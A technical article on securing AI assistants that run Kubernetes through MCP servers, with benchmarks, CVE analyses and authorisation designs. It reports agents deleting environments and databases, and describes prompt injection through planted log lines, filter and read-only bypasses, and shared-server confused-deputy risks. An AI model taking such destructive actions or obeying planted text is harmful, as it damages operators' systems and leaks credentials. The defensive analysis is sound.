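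Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the misconfigured role that caused the event could have led to the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. According to Amazon, the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking AWS spending, in one of 39 AWS regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim of a second event "entirely false".

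The accounts of the December event are compatible on the central point, because a role can be too broad and an AI tool can then choose a destructive action that the role permits. In its statement, Amazon didn't deny that Kiro was involved or address the reported decision to delete the environment. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error but pointed out that in this case an AI agent did. No public evidence settles whether a second event took place.

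According to the Financial Times, as reported by The Decoder, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Lampwick would find that difficult to copy because Dana has no colleague who could review her changes.

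### Agents often fail to repair Kubernetes faults

Benchmarks give a better idea of how often agents get operations work wrong, though most measure only whether the agent solved the problem, not what else it damaged.

*SREGym* (2026) tests how well agents diagnose and repair faults in live systems. Depending on the agent and the model, they identified the cause in 38.1% to 72.6% of cases and fixed the problem in 40.4% to 78.5%. Unrelated disturbances made diagnosis harder. In several cases, an agent pursuing an unrelated problem found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it didn't fit that problem.

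The agent with the best repair rate, Stratus running Claude Sonnet 4.6, can undo a failed attempt and try something else. This is a sensible way to fix a memory limit, but it doesn't help if the first attempt deletes a disk.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding of these tests and runs on a live Kubernetes system. The agent acts through 19 MCP tools while the test software introduces around sixty faults in an hour, several of them active at once. Some faults come from plausible changes to the code or configuration. The agent must group related alerts, find the cause of each fault and repair it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often grouped the alerts correctly and found causes, but they almost never completed a repair while the fault was still active.

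The test is deliberately harsh, since each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes and the agents could act only in short sessions that began every two minutes. Some of the missing repairs may therefore have been late rather than wrong. To account for safety, the scoring halves an agent's score for the whole run if it attempts even one forbidden action, such as deleting the benchmark's namespace or reading protected secrets. A separate measure gives the share of the agent's actions that were forbidden or reached beyond the services affected by the fault.

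*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) measures damage more directly, counting an action as harmful if it makes a service miss its performance target by more than 10% for over 30 seconds. In simulations, agents with unrestricted use of kubectl and a shell caused harm in 77% of incidents. Restricting them to a small set of checked actions reduced this to 4%. In tests on a small Kubernetes cluster with real faults, the restricted agents caused no observed harm, while the unrestricted ones often made things worse.

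The comparison suggests that the available actions have a large effect on how much damage an agent does, and AKS-MCP in read-write mode offers nearly the whole range of actions. The 77% figure is not a good estimate for Lampwick, because it depends on how the simulation modelled the agents' behaviour and the researchers were evaluating their own system.

### Will better models solve the problem?

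There is good evidence that better models cause harm less often. GPT-4.1 resisted the telemetry attack more often than GPT-4o. Older or weaker models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, caused harm in 23 of Wang and colleagues' tests in which none of the five main models had. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model they also tested, caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five main models on the same tests.

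That 12% comes from only 63 of the 108 tests. Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in another 30, and a setup error excluded the rest. If accurate, the figure is high for a program with administrator rights. The rate in everyday use should be much lower, because these tests recreate situations that have already gone wrong. But everyday use involves so many commands that even a low rate could produce harmful ones.

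If each attempt has a chance p of causing harm, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful result in n attempts is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

An attacker whose planted text works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. The chance of an accidental error also grows with the number of steps. Agents took an average of 68 steps per trial in *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026), a benchmark of 20 incidents in real software running on Kubernetes. If one step in a thousand were harmful, about 7% of tasks that long would include a harmful step. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model that ignores a planted line once will probably ignore it again, but a low error rate per step can still produce regular accidents.

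Better models are most likely to prevent mistakes when they can read the warning signs. In the rebuilt Replit case, a project file stated that the tests and the live site shared a database, so a more careful model could have noticed the danger before running the tests. Wang and colleagues also tried following each tool output with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. Harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%, and repeating the rule the agent was supposed to follow didn't help much either.

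The models could avoid the damage when warned of the hazard, but somebody had to know about it to write the warning. Suppose Dana's kubeconfig has two contexts, `aks-1` and `aks-2`, and only she knows that `aks-2` takes real payments. She asks the assistant to delete the old test deployments while `aks-2` is selected. A more capable model might prompt her to specify the cluster, but if it doesn't, it can't tell from the names that it is about to delete the live shop.

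## Do read-only modes and command filters hold?

Read-only modes and command filters stop many of the model's own mistakes, but researchers have repeatedly found ways past them. Much of the public evidence comes from mcp-server-kubernetes, the community server where an attacker could steal an operator's token by planting a log line. At least six of its flaws received CVE numbers between July 2025 and July 2026.

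### Each safeguard prevents a different accident

AKS-MCP has three access levels: `readonly`, `readwrite` and `admin`. At the default level, `readonly`, it blocks commands that change anything. If Dana asks why checkout is slow and the model tries to restart it, AKS-MCP blocks the restart and the model can only suggest it. With the default tools, `readwrite` and `admin` both allow every kind of operation, according to the *AKS-MCP* README. Only the older set of tools reserves an operation for `admin`, the one that fetches a cluster's credentials.

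A read-only assistant can still expose sensitive data. The README lists `get` among the permitted operations and does not exclude Secrets, so Dana should assume that the model can read the payment provider's key at any access level.

A namespace list protects against confusion between similar objects. If Dana permits only `storefront`, a model that mixes up two Deployments can't change the one in `checkout`. An empty list permits every namespace. The list can't restrict `call_az`, because Azure resources don't belong to Kubernetes namespaces.

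Tool allowlists remove whole kinds of action. AKS-MCP lets an administrator enable components by name, and Lampwick could leave out Helm and the Azure command line so that the model can't install a package or delete a node pool by mistake. In mcp-server-kubernetes, administrators can list the individual tools to allow in the `ALLOWED_TOOLS` setting. It also has read-only and non-destructive modes.

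AKS-MCP also has a denylist of Azure commands that return credentials. One prints an access token. Without the denylist, a model trying to fix a failed login might print a working token into the chat, and the editor would send it to the model's provider. Another command downloads a kubeconfig and normally switches kubectl to the cluster it describes, so blocking it also prevents the assistant from redirecting Dana's later commands without her noticing. `call_az` also blocks `az rest` at every access level, even for reading. That command can send a request to almost any Azure address, so its name reveals little about what a particular call will do.

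The ban on shell characters in `call_az` stops a badly written command from starting a second program or overwriting a file on Dana's laptop.

### Six flaws in mcp-server-kubernetes

| Flaw | Published | What the server left unchecked | Severity out of 10 | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53355 | July 2025 | Values it inserted into a shell command | 7.5 | 2.5.0 |
| CVE-2025-66404 | December 2025 | Text it passed to a shell inside a pod | 6.4 | 2.9.8 |
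| CVE-2026-39884 | April 2026 | Spaces in the values of a port-forwarding command | "High" | 3.5.0 |
| CVE-2026-46519 | May 2026 | Whether the administrator had permitted the tool | 8.8 | 3.6.0 |
| CVE-2026-47250 | June 2026 | Options the model supplied for kubectl | 6.1 | 3.7.0 |
| CVE-2026-61459 | July 2026 | Options placed in fields meant for names and types | 9.8 | 3.9.0 |

In the first flaw, several tools, including those for scaling and patching, built a kubectl command by inserting the model's values into a line of text, which the server then passed to the operating system's shell. The server didn't check the values for characters that a shell treats as instructions to start another program or write to a file, so a field meant for a namespace could carry a second command.

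That command ran on the computer hosting the server, outside the cluster. On Dana's laptop it would have had access to her files, her `az` login and her kubeconfig, and Kubernetes RBAC couldn't have blocked it because it didn't need to contact the API server. The advisory reproduced in Corgea's *MCP Server Kubernetes vulnerable to command injection in several tools* demonstrates the attack with text planted in a pod's log. The user asked only for the log, but the assistant then called the scaling tool with a hidden command in one field. OSV's *CVE-2025-53355* (2025) rates the severity 7.5, assuming the attack is complex and requires a user's involvement.

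The second flaw was in `exec_in_pod`, a tool for running commands in a container. It accepted a command as either a list of separate words or a line of text. It passed text unchecked to a shell inside the pod, so a caller could append further commands. Corgea's *mcp-server-kubernetes has potential security issue in exec_in_pod tool* lists reading secrets and installing backdoors among the possible consequences.

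How much this flaw gave an attacker is debatable, because the tool exists to run commands in pods and anyone able to call it already had most of that power. The flaw matters more if a person or program approves each command after checking only how it begins. Severity scores also differ. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-66404* (2025) lists a score of 6.4, which assumes the attacker already has high privileges, whereas Checkmarx's *CVE-2025-66404* rates it 8.8.

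The third flaw affected a tool that opens a connection from the operator's machine to a service inside the cluster. The server wrote the command as text and split it at every space, so a value containing spaces became several arguments. According to Corgea, an attacker could use the extra arguments to expose an internal database or administration page to the network, or to reach a namespace that was meant to be restricted. Snyk's *Arbitrary Argument Injection Affecting mcp-server-kubernetes package* (2026) rates the flaw as high severity.

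### The read-only mode hid tools but still ran them

CVE-2026-46519 let clients bypass the access controls in mcp-server-kubernetes. The server applied its three restriction settings to the list of tools it sent to clients, but not to the calls they made. In read-only mode, it removed the deletion tool from the list but still ran the tool for any client that sent its name. The tool names are public because the project is open source.

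Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security found the flaw. The advisory in CIRCL's *GHSA-CR22-WJX7-2W6M* (2026) describes a test of all three settings on a small live cluster. Each time, the deletion tool was missing from the list, but a direct call to it still deleted a pod. The advisory calls the access control "effectively cosmetic".

The settings probably prevented some mistakes, because a model normally chooses from the tools on its list. Planted text could give the model the name of a hidden tool, but some editors might refuse to send a call for a tool the server hadn't listed. An attacker who could reach the server over HTTP could call the hidden tool directly, without involving a model.

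The project documented HTTP deployments with several clients, and administrators used the restriction settings to limit what each client could do. An optional access token controlled only who could connect. If Lampwick had given a contractor a connection restricted to viewing resources, the contractor could still have deleted the checkout Deployment, as long as the server's own Kubernetes identity had permission to delete it. With a cluster-admin identity, any client that could connect could control the entire cluster. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-46519*, CISA rates the potential technical impact as "total".

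Version 3.6.0 runs the same check at the start of every call and returns an error if the administrator hasn't permitted the tool.

### A filter that missed two fields

After the token-theft flaw, the developers added a check for dangerous kubectl options, but it didn't cover everything that reached kubectl. In July 2026, George Chen received credit for CVE-2026-61459, a way to bypass the check in the tools for getting, describing and deleting resources.

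Each of these tools has one field for a resource's type and another for its name, both meant for ordinary words such as `pod` and `checkout`. But kubectl can interpret a value that begins with a dash as an option, whichever field it came from. A caller could therefore use either field to supply an option that the filter was meant to block, and kubectl would send the operator's token to the attacker's server. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-61459* (2026), this could give the attacker control of the whole cluster.

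One of the affected tools, `kubectl_get`, only reads. An administrator who had installed version 3.6.0 and allowed only `kubectl_get` would still have been exposed, even though the allowlist worked, because the tool could leak a credential with permission to change the cluster.

### Why the two token thefts scored 6.1 and 9.8

The two flaws had much the same outcome, but their scores are based on different attackers. The 6.1 is for an attacker who plants text and waits. The attack needs a user to act and conditions to be favourable, according to AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-47250 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026). The 9.8 is for an attacker who can strike over the network without an account, special conditions or anyone's help, according to the scoring details in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-57272* (2026).

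This difference accounts for most of the gap. Scoring the first flaw with the second one's assumptions about exposure raises its score from 6.1 to 8.6 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Most of the rest arises because the assessors counted only the loss of confidential information as damage from the first flaw, but for the second they also counted what an attacker could change or shut down.

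Neither score fits every installation. If Dana ran mcp-server-kubernetes on her laptop over stdio, the server wouldn't listen on the network, so an outsider would need planted text to exploit either flaw, and the 9.8 would overstate how easy the attack was. If Lampwick ran the server over HTTP without authentication, anyone who could reach it could exploit either flaw directly, and the 6.1 would be far too low.

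Some databases also give CVE-2026-61459 a score of 9.3. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61459* shows both figures, which come from different versions of CVSS.

### Two mistakes that developers keep making

Clients could still call the hidden deletion tool because the server checked the restriction when it listed tools but not when it ran them. Leaving a tool off the list only stops clients that limit themselves to listed tools. To fix this, the developers only had to apply the same rule again when a call arrived.

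The other mistake, which is harder to avoid, occurs when a server checks text by one set of rules and passes it to a program that follows another. In CVE-2025-53355, the server treated text as a namespace, but the shell interpreted it as a second command. In CVE-2026-61459, kubectl interpreted a supposed name as an option.

Fixing the shell flaw didn't prevent the second one. The person who reported the shell flaw recommended bypassing the shell by starting kubectl directly and passing each argument separately. By April 2026, every tool except port forwarding did this correctly, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Mcp-Server-Kubernetes package*. But kubectl still interprets the arguments it receives, and Chen's report three months later concerned some of those tools.

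Other developers have made the same mistake. mcp-kubernetes-server, an unrelated project with a similar name, has settings meant to disable writing and deletion. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59376* (2025) explains that the server checked only the first word of a command, so a caller could get a deletion through by putting a harmless read in front of it. A second flaw let callers run commands on the server's own machine even in read-only mode, and Averlon's *CVE-2025-59377* gives it a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

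In March 2026, the Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Microsoft Azure MCP AzureCliService Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) described a similar flaw in a Microsoft component, which used a caller's text in a system command without validating it properly. The flaw, which also scored 9.8, let an attacker run code as the server without logging in.

A server with narrow tools can avoid much of this by accepting only values in a valid format. Most Kubernetes object names may contain only lowercase letters, digits, hyphens and dots, and must begin with a letter or digit. A server that enforces this rule doesn't need a list of dangerous options, because options begin with a hyphen and would be rejected as names. A server that calls the Kubernetes API directly, like Red Hat's, goes further by using neither a shell nor kubectl.

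`call_kubectl` can't use such a simple rule, because options are a normal part of the command lines it accepts.

### How common are these faults?

In 2026, Akamai presented a review of about 300 official MCP servers of all kinds. Its researchers built an automated, partly AI-based tool to examine how each server authenticated callers, limited their rights and passed commands to the system behind it. They described vulnerabilities in three servers, all of which give assistants access to databases.

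The server for Apache Doris checked the text of each query but not a separate field for the database name. It then placed that field in front of the query, so an attacker could use the field to run other commands. The validator also examined only the first part of the combined text. CVE-2026-61459 involved a similar mistake, in which the filter checked only some fields.

StarTree's server for Apache Pinot accepted any query that began with `SELECT`, the usual first word of a request to read data. It also accepted requests over HTTP without authentication. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. StarTree has since added an optional login, which reduces the risk, but Akamai reports that the weak query check is still in the code.

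Anyone who could connect to the third server, for Alibaba's database service, could search descriptions of a company's tables. Alibaba decided not to fix this, but Apache released a patch for the flaw in Doris about a month after Akamai reported it.

Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem, but it doesn't report how many of the 300 had flaws. The three cases can't be used to estimate a rate, because Akamai chose them as examples and its automated search may have missed some flaws. The review offers little evidence about Kubernetes servers, but it does show that well-known projects with their own security checks make the same kinds of mistakes as mcp-server-kubernetes, so one team's carelessness doesn't fully explain that project's record.

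### AKS-MCP's maintainers don't call the access level a security boundary

The AKS-MCP maintainers describe the access level as "a guardrail to reduce accidental damage". They say it isn't a security boundary against a malicious caller and that nobody should use it to contain someone they don't trust.

Their main reason is that every call runs under the same identity, so any caller gets the server's full rights. The denylist doesn't restrict what a caller can do either, because it covers only Azure commands, not kubectl, Helm or the two networking tools.

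The access level is also easy to change, because it is only an argument in a configuration file. For a single project, that file is `.vscode/mcp.json`, in the same folder as the code. A coding assistant that can edit the project's files might be able to raise its own access level, although the editor may ask Dana to approve the edit or the server restart.

This is more honest than presenting the setting as an access control, as mcp-server-kubernetes did. It also fits the evidence, since a filter for a language as large as kubectl's is unlikely to catch everything. But users may miss this, because the Microsoft product documentation calls the three levels "sets of permissions". Someone who reads only that page could easily conclude that `readonly` limits the assistant as firmly as a Kubernetes role would.

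### Why keep safeguards that an attacker can bypass?

The safeguards take little effort. AKS-MCP starts in read-only mode, and Dana can add a namespace list in one line. When she needs to make a repair, the assistant can write the command for her to paste into her own terminal. That takes a few seconds and makes her more likely to read the command before running it.

These controls also guard against accidents, which made up most of the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues catalogued. A model that misreads a log and tries to delete a Deployment isn't trying to disguise the command, so even a simple filter will probably recognise it. The ban on shell characters also helps against attackers, because it blocks the route used in the first mcp-server-kubernetes flaw.

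There are two good objections to relying on read-only mode. The first is that if it blocks a repair at three in the morning, Dana has a reason to switch to `readwrite`, and the setting stays in the file until she changes it back. The second is that a read-only label can make a dangerous login seem acceptable. If Lampwick left the assistant with cluster-admin rights because AKS-MCP was in read-only mode, a single command that the filter missed could delete the checkout Deployment.

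## What changes when several people share one assistant?

Until now, Dana has been the only person at Lampwick with an assistant. Suppose Theo, the web developer, wants one too. He could run AKS-MCP on his own laptop, or the company could run one server on its network for everyone.

A local server uses the login of the person who started it, so Theo's assistant can't do anything in the cluster that Theo can't. A shared server normally uses its own identity, such as a service account or a managed identity, so Kubernetes checks that identity's permissions no matter who sent the request.

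### Two people send the same request

Suppose Lampwick's shared server runs as a service account with cluster-admin rights because Dana wants to use it for repairs. Dana types "scale checkout down to one copy", and Theo types the same thing on another day. The model writes the same tool call each time, and the shared server sends the Kubernetes API server the same request with the same token. The API server accepts both requests, even though Theo has no rights in `checkout` and would have received a 403 error if he had run the command himself.

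| Who asks | With their own `kubectl` | Through a local server | Through the shared server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Theo | Refused | Refused | Allowed |

The shared server is a confused deputy, because it uses its broad rights for someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the company's billing file, which was in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the file.

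To misuse Dana's local assistant, Theo had to plant text in a log and hope the model followed it. With a shared server, he can simply ask the assistant to make a change or give him the payment provider's key. He may also do harm without meaning to, if he believes that he is changing a test copy.

Lampwick could cut the server's rights down to Theo's, but then Dana couldn't use it for repairs. A single identity will nearly always have too many rights for some callers or too few for others.

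Making people log in to the server doesn't solve this by itself. MCP Dataverse's *Managed Identity* describes a shared server for Dataverse, a Microsoft business database. Users connect with their own Entra accounts and the server checks each login, but it then queries the database with its own managed identity, so the database applies that identity's permissions to everyone. A Kubernetes server built this way would block people who can't log in but would still let Theo shrink the checkout service.

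### AKS-MCP gained a remote mode and then lost it

When Microsoft launched AKS-MCP in August 2025, it suggested running the server locally or inside a cluster while the wider community settled on a secure design for remote servers. In October, Yu's *How to Deploy AKS MCP Server on AKS with Workload Identity* showed how to install a copy in a cluster for several people and programs to use. Yu argued that this would spare users from each installing the server, let autonomous agents connect, and collect the logs in one place.

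Yu's server logs in to Azure through workload identity. Its managed identity has the Contributor role for the resource group that holds the cluster and related resources, and the server's service account has the cluster-admin role. He starts AKS-MCP in read-write mode and configures it to accept HTTP requests from anywhere in the cluster without requiring callers to log in.

He warns three times that these rights are too broad for production, but his warnings address what the server may do, not who may call it. He suggests network policies as a later step. If Lampwick had copied the demonstration without them, any program Theo deployed in `storefront` could have called the server and used its cluster-admin rights.

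AKS-MCP could already authenticate callers by then, because version 0.0.8 had added OAuth support around September 2025 (NewReleases, *github Azure/aks-mcp v0.0.8*). But about three months later, the developers turned OAuth off by default in the server's Helm chart (NewReleases, *github Azure/aks-mcp v0.0.12*).

In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation recommended the remote mode for production environments with "shared tooling, consistent permissions across users". Consistent permissions are what let Theo change `checkout`. The Helm chart left OAuth off. It also left off ingress, the Kubernetes feature that makes a service reachable from outside the cluster, but the page's sample command for turning ingress on didn't turn on OAuth. Running that command unchanged would have let outside callers reach the server without logging in, unless something else in front of it checked them.

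By November 2026, *AKS-MCP* supported only a local server over stdio, according to its README. The maintainers also ruled out putting the server behind a proxy or gateway, and they placed third-party programs that connect it to a network outside the project's "security and support boundary".

The README gives no date for the withdrawal and mentions no incident that led to it, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have announced it separately. Developers were still working on remote use in March 2026, when version 0.0.16 began skipping the server's own Azure login if an administrator accepted only tokens, according to NewReleases. This suggests they were trying to let callers use their own credentials. A third-party directory, Automation Switch's *azure aks mcp*, still listed the HTTP transport in May. The withdrawal probably came after March, but the month is uncertain because directories can be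 slow to update.

The maintainers give no explicit reason for removing the network transports, but they note that doing so also removes the "remote-caller threat model". The choice was sensible for a program that runs every call under one identity, since safe sharing would have required a different way of running commands, and taking the server off the network was much simpler.

In June 2026, Microsoft's product documentation did not reflect the withdrawal. Neither did *3 posts tagged with "MCP"*, an index page on the AKS blog, which still listed Yu's guide first. The date of the withdrawal isn't public, so these pages may still have been correct then, or at least when Microsoft last edited them. A team that already runs a shared copy is using an older version, and the maintainers no longer harden the program for shared use.

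### Azure MCP Server can act in the caller's name

By contrast, Microsoft designed Azure MCP Server 2.0, released in April 2026, for companies that want to host one server for their developers and internal agents. An administrator can have the server call Azure with a managed identity, which again gives every caller the same rights. Or the administrator can use the on-behalf-of flow, in which the server calls Azure as the user who sent the request.

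Fox (2026) sets out how a user signs in to an MCP server through Entra ID, and Archestra's *Entra On-Behalf-Of flow for MCP, explained* covers the exchange that follows. If Lampwick used this flow, a request from Theo would go through six steps:

1. Theo's editor calls the server without a token. The server returns error 401 and the address of a document that identifies the login service.
2. Theo signs in through his browser, and Entra ID gives the editor an access token meant only for this MCP server.
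3. The editor repeats the call with the token. The server checks who issued it, whether it is still valid and whether it names this server as its recipient.
4. The server sends Theo's token to Entra ID together with its own credential, and asks for a token for Azure Resource Manager in Theo's name.
5. Entra ID returns a second token, which identifies Theo as the user and the server as the application.
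6. The server calls Azure Resource Manager with the second token, and Azure checks Theo's roles.

If Theo asks the server to delete the cluster, Azure rejects the request, but it will carry out the same request if Dana sends it through the same server.

This takes more work than attaching a managed identity. Lampwick would have to register the server as an application in Entra ID, give it a credential and permit it to request tokens for Azure. The server would have to keep each user's tokens separate, because a mix-up in its cache could give Theo one of Dana's tokens. Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, performs the token exchange for agents it hosts. The developer of a self-hosted MCP server has to program the exchange, according to an answer in the Microsoft Q&A thread *example for on behalf of flow in azure ai foundry*.

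A server that also runs kubectl needs another token exchange, because the cluster's API server doesn't accept a token for Azure Resource Manager. If the server exchanged tokens for Azure but kept using a cluster-admin kubeconfig for Kubernetes, Theo couldn't delete the cluster but could still delete everything in it.

The flow restores the difference between Theo's and Dana's rights, but if Dana's assistant obeys a planted instruction, it still acts with her rights. An intruder on the server could also collect the tokens of everyone using it.

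Acting on a user's behalf also requires a user, and an agent that checks the cluster at four in the morning has none. For agents in general, Microsoft (2026) recommends logging in to MCP servers with Entra Agent ID, which gives an agent its own identity so nobody has to embed a secret in it.

### A function that didn't require a login

A shared server has to check the caller on every function, and Microsoft disclosed a failure to do so in Azure MCP Server shortly before version 2.0 came out. The flaw, CVE-2026-32211, let an attacker without an account obtain information over the network. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-32211* lists an official fix and no known attacks. CISA judged on April 3, 2026 that attackers could automate an attack and that the potential technical impact was total, according to Exploit Intel's *Azure MCP Server Information Disclosure Vulnerability*.

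It is unclear which software had the flaw. Exploit Intel shows that the CVE record lists the affected product as Azure Web Apps, Microsoft's web hosting service. PolicyLayer's *Azure MCP Server Missing Authentication* instead attributes the flaw to the MCP package for Azure DevOps, a separate product for managing code and work items. If the record is right, Microsoft may have fixed a service it runs itself, leaving customers nothing to install. PolicyLayer is right to call the disclosure terse, because an administrator can't tell from it whether a self-hosted copy was ever exposed.

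The sources also give different severity scores, 7.5 out of 10 from STAR Labs and 9.1 from Exploit Intel. The difference depends on whether an attacker could alter data as well as read it. STAR Labs also lists a "temporal" score of 7.9, which adjusts the base score for factors such as whether a fix exists. This adjustment can't raise a score, so 7.9 can't come from 7.5. Multiplying 9.1 by adjustment factors of 0.91 and 0.95 does give about 7.9, so Microsoft probably assigned the 9.1.

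The command injection flaw that the Zero Day Initiative reported also required no login. It was still unpatched when the organisation published it in March 2026, six months after the report.

### A token can name both the user and the assistant

Entra's flow is one company's version of a more general idea. The OAuth standard for token exchange lets a program present two tokens, one for the user and one for itself, and receive a third that names both. The important fields might look like this:

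```json
{
  "sub": "theo@lampwick.example",
  "aud": "https://cluster.lampwick.example",
  "act": { "sub": "kubernetes-assistant" }
}
```

In the token, `sub` is the person whose rights apply, `aud` is the service that should accept the token, and `act` is the program acting for that person. Because `act` identifies the program separately, a service could let Dana delete a Deployment herself but refuse when her assistant tries it under her name. No service can make that distinction when both use the same plain login.

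The server needs an identity it can prove, and the company needs a login service that supports this kind of exchange. The service that receives the request also has to use the `act` field. The Kubernetes API server ignores this field by default, so it would treat the request as Theo's. Where administrators control how the API server interprets tokens, they can copy the field into the user's details, where an admission rule can use it. Such a rule still couldn't stop the assistant from fetching a Secret that Theo is allowed to read.

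### Impersonation headers are easy to grant too broadly

With the `impersonate` permission, a shared server can act for a user in Kubernetes without a second token. It authenticates to the API server as itself and adds headers that name someone else:

```http
GET /api/v1/namespaces/checkout/pods
Authorization: Bearer (the server's own token)
Impersonate-User: theo@lampwick.example
Impersonate-Group: web-developers
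```

The API server applies Theo's permissions instead of the shared server's own, so this request for the pods in `checkout` fails.

Theo doesn't prove his identity to the API server, so Kubernetes relies on the shared server to supply the right name. The shared server must therefore authenticate every caller and discard any impersonation headers they send. It must also supply the user's groups, since Kubernetes doesn't look them up. If it takes them from an outdated list, Theo may keep the rights of a team he has left.

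If Dana lets the server impersonate every user and group, the server can impersonate the built-in group `system:masters`, whose members bypass RBAC. The server then has the equivalent of cluster-admin rights, even though its role grants only the `impersonate` verb. A bug that let a caller choose which group the server impersonates would give the caller those rights.

Dana can avoid most of this by listing the permitted names:

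```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["users"]
  verbs: ["impersonate"]
  resourceNames: ["theo@lampwick.example"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["groups"]
  verbs: ["impersonate"]
  resourceNames: ["web-developers"]
```

With this role, an intruder on the server could impersonate Theo but not Dana. If Dana adds her own name to the role so that she can use the server too, the intruder could also impersonate her. The impersonation headers work only on the Kubernetes API server, so a shared server that manages Azure resources needs another method for those.

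### What the protocol requires of a shared server

The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules are optional. Under its *Authorization* (2026) specification, a server that supports authorisation over HTTP should follow the rules, while a stdio server should take its credentials from its environment, as AKS-MCP does. A server that follows the rules must check a token on every HTTP request and accept only tokens issued for it. It can also require a scope, which is a label in the token that permits a kind of operation, and reject requests without that scope with error 403. A shared server could use scopes to limit Theo to its read-only tools.

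The rules also forbid a server from passing the caller's token on to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token for each service behind the server, as in the on-behalf-of flow. If a server accepted tokens meant for other services, a token stolen from an unrelated program would work on it too. Passing tokens along also lets callers avoid limits and monitoring that depend on knowing which program a token was for.

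Some Kubernetes MCP servers forward callers' tokens anyway. Red Hat's documented setup for its OpenShift service on Azure has a `passthrough` mode, in which the MCP server sends the caller's own token to the API server. The MCP server uses its service account only to find the API server. Red Hat warns against giving the MCP server a public address before authentication works.

Forwarding Theo's token prevents the confused deputy problem, since the API server checks Theo's rights, but the protocol bans it. For a single internal server in front of a single cluster, forwarding is much safer than a shared cluster-admin account. The ban makes more sense as a server takes on more services, because a thief can do more with a token that several of them accept. Exchanging the token for a new one prevents the confused deputy problem without breaking the ban, but is more complicated to set up.

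| Method | What the server has to do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| On-behalf-of flow | Check each token, prove its own identity to Entra ID and obtain a token for each service | An intruder on the server can use the tokens of all current users |
| Token exchange naming the assistant | The same, with a login service that can name both parties | The receiving service may ignore the assistant's name |
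| Impersonation headers | Authenticate users, discard callers' own headers, and supply the right names and groups | A broad grant amounts to full control of the cluster |
| Token forwarding | Pass the token on without storing or logging it | It breaks the protocol's rule, and a stolen token works directly on the cluster |

A server can follow all the protocol's rules and still be a confused deputy. The rules cover the token a caller presents and forbid the server from passing it on, but they allow the server to use a managed identity for the next step. The protocol's section on confused deputies covers a narrower problem, in which a server that relays logins to another company's service lets an attacker's program obtain a token without the user's consent.

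The July 2026 version of the specification mainly protects users from being tricked during login. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* explains that an assistant application may be registered with many login services at once, which makes it prone to mix-up attacks. Suppose Dana's editor connects to Lampwick's server, which uses Entra ID, and to a supplier's server, whose login service an attacker controls. The attacker tries to make the editor send an Entra ID login code to the attacker's login service, and could then exchange the code for access.

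The editor must now record which service it started the login with and check that against the name in the reply before sending the code anywhere. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that credentials from one login service must stay with that service. Login services don't yet have to include their name, so if one omits it and hasn't promised to include it, the editor continues without the check. The specification's developers expect to make the name mandatory in a later version.

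The same version deprecates dynamic client registration, which lets an application register itself at any time with a login service that has never dealt with it. In the replacement, the application's identifier is a web address where the login service can read the application's details. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) also describes an extension in the release candidate that lets a company decide centrally who can connect to which servers. With this extension, Dana could remove Theo's access to every MCP server from one place when he leaves.

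According to WorkOS, which sells login software, many servers still don't check whether a token was meant for them, even though the check was required before the July version. Lampwick should test this itself by sending the server a valid token issued for another program and confirming that the server refuses it.

### Local servers can start the wrong program

Giving Dana and Theo separate local servers avoids the confused deputy problem in the table, because each server has only its owner's rights. But the assistant application starts a local server by running a command from a configuration file, so anyone who can edit that file can choose which command runs.

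In April 2026 the security company OX Security published an attack on applications that let outsiders supply this configuration. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the researchers began with GPT Researcher, an AI research tool that let users set up their own stdio server by entering a command and its arguments. The tool ran whatever they entered on its own host, even when the command didn't start an MCP server and the tool returned an error. The researchers traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original code for the protocol, which many other projects build on.

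Researchers ran commands on six companies' live services and made more than 30 reports to developers, which led to 10 CVEs rated high or critical. Those results are stronger evidence than the headline figure of 200,000 servers at risk, which doesn't show how many of the servers accept configuration from strangers.

Anthropic called the behaviour expected and didn't consider it a valid vulnerability, because changing the configuration file requires "explicit user permission". It later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio servers and to make developers responsible for securing their own code. OX replied that tens of thousands of developers couldn't each be expected to find and fix a weakness in official code they trust.

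Both positions are reasonable, but for different programs. Anthropic's answer fits Dana's laptop, where the file exists to tell her editor which program to run, and someone who can already edit her files and start programs gains little from it. It doesn't fit a website that accepts the same settings from the public, because the person entering the command doesn't own the machine and the owner doesn't approve the command. Developers of such websites made the direct mistake, but OX reasonably argues that safer official code would have prevented many of them from making it.

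Lampwick's risk lies between those two cases. If the team keeps AKS-MCP's `.vscode/mcp.json` with the shop's code, Theo can edit it too. An intruder who took over Theo's account could then change the command that starts the server. The next time Dana opened the project and let her editor start the server, the intruder's program would run under her login, with access to her kubeconfig.

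## How should the assistant's access be limited?

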